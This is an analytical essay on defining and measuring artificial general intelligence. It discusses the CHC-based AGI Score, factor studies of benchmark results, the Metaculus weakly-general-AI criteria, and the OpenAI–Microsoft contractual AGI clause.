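One of the working-memory tasks is to put "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" into order. A person has to hold the words in mind while rearranging them. A language model's input stays available while it writes the answer, so the task may not require anything like the human ability. GPT-4 scored both points for working memory with text, although it scored 0 for reasoning. Another test uses the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour, because they can't help reading the word. A machine that shows no delay may just lack the habit of reading the word automatically.

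Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They do not assume that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other tests in machines, as it does in people. They say they gave all domains equal weight because they do not know which abilities matter most in AI systems. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the case for applying CHC theory to machines, because correlations between people's scores are the main evidence that the theory has identified the right broad abilities. If similar correlations do not hold among machines, the theory provides a good list of things to test but no reason to think that a machine's abilities divide in the same way.

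The list may also have gaps, because factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. If every healthy adult could do something equally well, no factor would appear for it, even though machines might fail at it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding tasks that would be pointless in an IQ test, such as saying whether an animated scene is physically possible, but they had to think of these tasks themselves.

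Several researchers have looked for a general factor in the scores of AI models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer treats language models as if they were people taking an IQ test. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough data to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. He then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, this component captured 90% of the variation, far more than *g* does in people.

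This does not show that the models share one general ability. If psychologists gave an intelligence test to children aged 5 to 15 and ignored their ages, they would also find a very strong general factor, because older children do better at almost everything. Newer models likewise do better than older ones at almost everything. Models also learn from overlapping data, and their developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges all these differences from human testing.

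He also divided the models by release date and compared their results on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The drop came when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, which separated reasoning from recall, but he warns that four models are too few to confirm this. Still, if the pattern can change so much within two years, a structure found in one generation of models may not hold for the next.

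A larger study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer and Reynolds both discuss, covered 591 models and 12 tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, but the four narrower abilities beneath it did not form an interpretable pattern. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the tests measure achievement, meaning what a model has learned, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. Their results offer some support for the top layer of CHC theory in machines, but the AGI Score takes its ten domains from the middle layer.

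Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined such divisions more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different properties, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with the same subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other tests of bias did.

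These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are a single ability in machines. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and such large differences in overall quality could hide finer differences between abilities, as differences in age would among the children. But psychologists separate broad abilities in people because scores on tests of the same ability correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities, and Desai and colleagues often did not find this pattern in models.

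Many AI benchmarks have weak evidence of validity. Reynolds cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, who documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 benchmarks for language models. He also describes a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people. The answers reproduced correlations predicted by theory, such as 0.47 between sexism and racism. But for both traits, ranking the models by their behavior in matching practical tasks roughly reversed the order from the questionnaires. The questionnaires measure attitudes, not abilities, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the AGI Score. It does show that familiar correlations are not enough to establish that a test measures the same thing in machines as in people.

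### From ten domains to everything else

Even if every test measured the right ability, a high total might not mean that the system was general. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. But suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. The same observations support two different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, and we need some other reason to expect those emeralds to be green.

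Likewise, a system that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may have a general ability, or it may be good only at short tasks that come with all the necessary information. Both hypotheses fit the results, and testing a fourth subject with the same kind of task would not help to decide between them. Reynolds gives an example from legal research. Companies offered tools that searched trusted databases and advertised them as free of made-up answers. When researchers tested two of these tools on actual queries, they found made-up answers in more than 17% of cases.

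The AGI Score is less open to this objection than most batteries, because its memory tests last for days and some of its tasks involve films, speech or drawing. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rightly observes that the definition guarantees breadth only across the ten domains. It does not require a system to handle conditions unlike those in the tests, and that ability is much of what people want from general intelligence.

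### What kind of definition is it?

The AGI Score fails the openness test as an analysis of what "general intelligence" means. Chollet could accept that a system had scored 100% and still ask whether it had learned its skills efficiently, and Feser could ask whether it understood anything, without either of them misunderstanding the term.

The definition does no better as a discovery, since the studies of AI scores do little to meet the three conditions that thermometers eventually met. One possible counterexample is a system that thinks as well as any professor but takes an hour over each sentence. It would lose points for speed and fluency, and so miss 100%, though many people would call it generally intelligent. Someone who insists that speed is essential is choosing how to use the term.

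The score could be mere evidence of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the separate datasets roughly this way, as evidence that helps a grader decide whether a system has an ability. But they make a stronger claim about the total, that 100% signifies AGI. Their proposal makes most sense as an explication. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts it as an advantage that they took the domains from a theory psychologists had developed for other reasons, because nobody can then quietly drop a domain after a favourite system fails it. The ten separate scores are also useful because they show developers what is missing.

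If the definition is an explication, Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply to the factor studies. They say that humans are the only general intelligence we know, and that CHC theory is the best available account of human abilities. They do not have to claim that a machine's abilities are related to one another as ours are, because their definition requires full marks in all ten domains, regardless of which scores tend to rise together. They also have separate names for other things that people have called AGI. A "replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and a "recursive AI" can carry out AI research without human help. A critic who cares mainly about jobs can use one of those terms and leave "AGI" for a machine that matches an educated adult.

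This reply works if "general" just means "as broad as a human being", but it doesn't help with other kinds of intelligence. An alien who couldn't hear and thought very slowly might be brilliant, yet a machine with the same abilities would score well below 100%.

Even if we accept the human standard, gaps in the list would be a problem. Suppose a system scored 100% but could not do something that every adult can do and that no psychologist had thought to test. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep their definition and call the system an AGI, although it did not match an educated adult. Or they could add the missing ability to the list, but that would change the criteria after a machine had met them.

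## Contracts and forecasts: definitions chosen for a purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted other people to adopt their definition of AGI. A definition in a contract or bet needs much less agreement, because only the parties have to accept it, and only for that contract or bet. A lease may state that "month" means thirty days. A tenant can correctly object that February is shorter, but he still owes the rent after thirty days.

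Someone who defines AGI by a benchmark can defend the definition in the same way. They have decided to use the term for systems that reach a certain score, and they never claimed that those systems would be intelligent in any other sense. Critics can still ask whether the systems are, but the answer would not make the definition wrong. Moore did not object to speakers who merely announce how they will use a word, so this is a good defence against his argument, although the definition may still serve its purpose badly.

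### Four tasks on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asked its users for the date of the first AI system that meets four criteria:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was meant for a chatbot that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation.
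- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the dataset Winogrande. These questions ask what a word refers to, for example what "it" is in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission test, from about 2015 to 2020. It sees only images of the pages, and its training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
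- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all of this, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. The system should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

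The question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is doubtful for the third, since three quarters of students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile.

The label has changed since 2020. In an earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a system that met the criteria was "an artificial general intelligence". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows that by March 2023 the label was "weakly general AI", though the four criteria were the same word for word. If the definition is only a decision, the new name made no difference, because the same system would resolve the question on the same day. But readers would draw different conclusions from a forecast of AGI by 2027 and a forecast of weakly general AI by 2027, so there was good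 reason to change the label.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

This count is generous. Mollick named three systems, but the question requires a single one, although later models can presumably do what all three did. Developers seldom publish their training data in full, so outsiders cannot count the SAT exams in it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had called the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. But students chatting for five minutes are not very determined adversaries, and the interrogators who mistook GPT-4.5 for a human in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly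 made small talk.

Metaculus was still collecting forecasts on the question in July 2026. It is hard to tell whether current systems are unable to explore the 24 rooms or whether no developer has tried to show that they can.

### Resolving "yes" without AGI

According to *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a developer could take a model such as GPT-5 and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would count as unified because a single network would do all three, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. It would also have to pass the Turing test, but the right persona might be enough for that.

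Metaculus forecasters seem to expect something like this. In October 2025 their median date for weakly general AI was October 2027, while their median for a more demanding question about the "first general AI system" was June 2033. By late July 2026 the medians listed on Metaculus were August 2028 and October 2032. So together they expect several years in which the first question has resolved "yes" but nobody has built a general AI system by the second question's standard.

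Some people doubt even the second standard. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, pays out if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that resolves the more demanding question "AGI". The market stood at 76%. It was very small, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion, but its bettors faced Moore's question. They took for granted that the system would meet the criteria and bet on whether it would be AGI.

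The Metaculus question is still useful to somebody who wants to know when a machine will do these four things. But we can't treat a forecast of that date as a forecast of AGI's arrival unless we have some other reason to expect the two to coincide.

### The clause in Microsoft's agreement

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. A charter can leave "most economically valuable work" vague, but a contract with this provision needs a definition precise enough for both companies to determine when those rights end.

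In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement described in documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the agreement, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This threshold makes sense as a contract term because it kept Microsoft, one of those early investors, from losing its rights before OpenAI had the means to pay what it had promised. It would be absurd as an account of what "AGI" means, since a company could earn $100 billion by putting advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, and a company that gave away a brilliant system would earn nothing.

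In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that their revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

If the reported profit threshold was still in force, the expert panel would have had to do more than read OpenAI's accounts, because the threshold concerned what the systems were *able* to earn. Suppose OpenAI had made $20 billion from a new system and declared that the system could make the other $80 billion. To check that claim, the panel would have had to estimate what the system would earn if OpenAI sold it widely, which depends on rivals' prices and the cost of computing as well as on how capable the system is. If the panel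 had applied the charter's definition instead, it would have had to decide what counts as most economically valuable work, and whether OpenAI's evidence came from fair tests.

The panel was also useful because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a motive to dispute any number the other produced. An outside verdict would settle who owed what, but people could still have asked whether the system was AGI.

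Some people distrust a numerical score and want a panel of experts to decide, but this does not satisfy everyone either. The betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that a system had met the Metaculus standard. One user refused to bet because they thought such experts were biased, and asked for a definition instead.

The agreement did set numerical limits on computing power, which engineers can measure without agreeing about intelligence. These limits applied to Microsoft's models if the company used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been achieved.

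In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had not changed the contractual definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. The terms that Microsoft (2026) published in April made both irrelevant. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison interpreted these terms as ending the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

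The companies could drop their definition without finding it false, because dates and a cap on payments served the same purpose and left less to dispute. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that by September OpenAI's president was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a description that would be hard to enforce in court.

### Measuring economically valuable work

The charter's definition is harder to measure than it sounds. In an economy of six clerks, who each earn $40,000 a year, and four surgeons, who each earn $150,000, a system might outperform every clerk and no surgeon. It could do most people's jobs, but the clerks earn only $240,000 of the $840,000 paid in wages, or about 29%. Whether it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" would depend on whether we count workers or wages.

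If we count wages, the system can also move further from the threshold by succeeding. Suppose employers adopt it and the price of clerical work falls by 90%. That work is then worth $24,000 out of $624,000, or about 4%, although the system does it as well as before. The charter could specify a particular year's wages as the standard, but that would be another decision not contained in the definition.

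Benchmark makers have tried to measure this kind of work more directly, with tests that represent paid professional tasks or jobs that take many steps with software tools. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) asked whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks do not. He studied twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, using scores taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Results on all twelve were available for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

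If paid work draws on a distinct ability, the four economic benchmarks should form a separate factor, as tests of a single human ability do. But by a rule Zhu set in advance, one factor was enough for all twelve benchmarks, and the average correlation between them was 0.79.

Zhu's other test had a different result. He predicted the models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks, first using one general factor and then using three. Three factors explained about 4 percentage points more of the variation in the scores, so a single index does miss something. But three factors also improved the predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, which suggests that the missing information is not specifically economic. The advantage also reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

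Perhaps being good at paid work is just being good at tests in general, in which case any broad benchmark would serve the charter. Or the economic benchmarks may leave out whatever makes a job different from a test, such as a client who changes her mind. We can't tell which is right from Zhu's data, because he compared benchmarks with one another and did not examine real economic effects.

Another gap is that factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, while the charter compares them with people. If every model gained ten points on every benchmark, the correlations between benchmarks would all stay the same, even if the models had overtaken human workers.

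### What a definition should declare

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, classifies systems by performance and generality instead of relying on a single threshold. The lowest performance level is Emerging, which is roughly the level of an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso follow, at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman is better than anyone. Generality separates systems built for a narrow range of tasks from those that handle a wide one. The paper classifies the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system, and the language models of 2023 as general but only Emerging, because they fell short of a skilled adult on most tasks.

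With two scales, someone can admire a chess program without thinking it is nearly a general intelligence. Because Morris and colleagues name no benchmark, a faulty answer key or leaked questions would not damage their definition either. But two people can accept the scheme and still disagree about whether a system is Competent. Anyone putting "Competent AGI" into a contract would have to choose the tests or appoint another panel.

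*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sets out what anyone who chooses a definition for a purpose should make public. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort, so the paper's framework requires a definition to state these. It should also be public who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the criteria later.

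The Metaculus question does fairly well by this standard. Its tasks and thresholds are public, and everyone knows in advance who will settle a dispute, although one of the judges wrote the criteria. Microsoft and OpenAI's clause does badly because both companies had a great deal of money at stake, and the public learned of the profit threshold from a news report about investor documents. The panel provided a certifier, but outsiders could hardly have checked its verdict against a definition they had not seen.

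The framework's creator, J. E. Aguilera Briones, also applied it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels, human ability profiles or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones left it undecided without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the method more than it settles whether current systems are AGI. The method cannot be applied to claims that come with no definition, test or threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave any of these when they suggested that AGI had arrived.

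### From the label to a conclusion

A stipulation is safe until someone infers from the label what nobody stipulated. OpenAI's two definitions make this easy to do. Suppose that the profit threshold were still in force and that OpenAI's systems reached it. Someone might then reason as follows:

1. OpenAI's systems are able to generate $100 billion in profit.
2. Systems with that ability are AGI, by the agreement with Microsoft.
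3. AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, by OpenAI's charter.
4. So OpenAI's systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Each definition is harmless by itself, and nobody could refute either by asking whether such systems are really intelligent. But the argument is invalid, because "AGI" means one thing in step 2 and another in step 3. An employer who dismissed her staff because of step 4 would be relying on a claim that neither definition supports.

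Like the follower of Spencer whom Moore criticised, the person who reasons this way wants a statement that is true by definition and also tells us something new. If he replaces the label in step 3 with the contract's definition, he gets "systems able to generate $100 billion in profit outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a claim about the labour market, and he would need evidence to know whether it is true.
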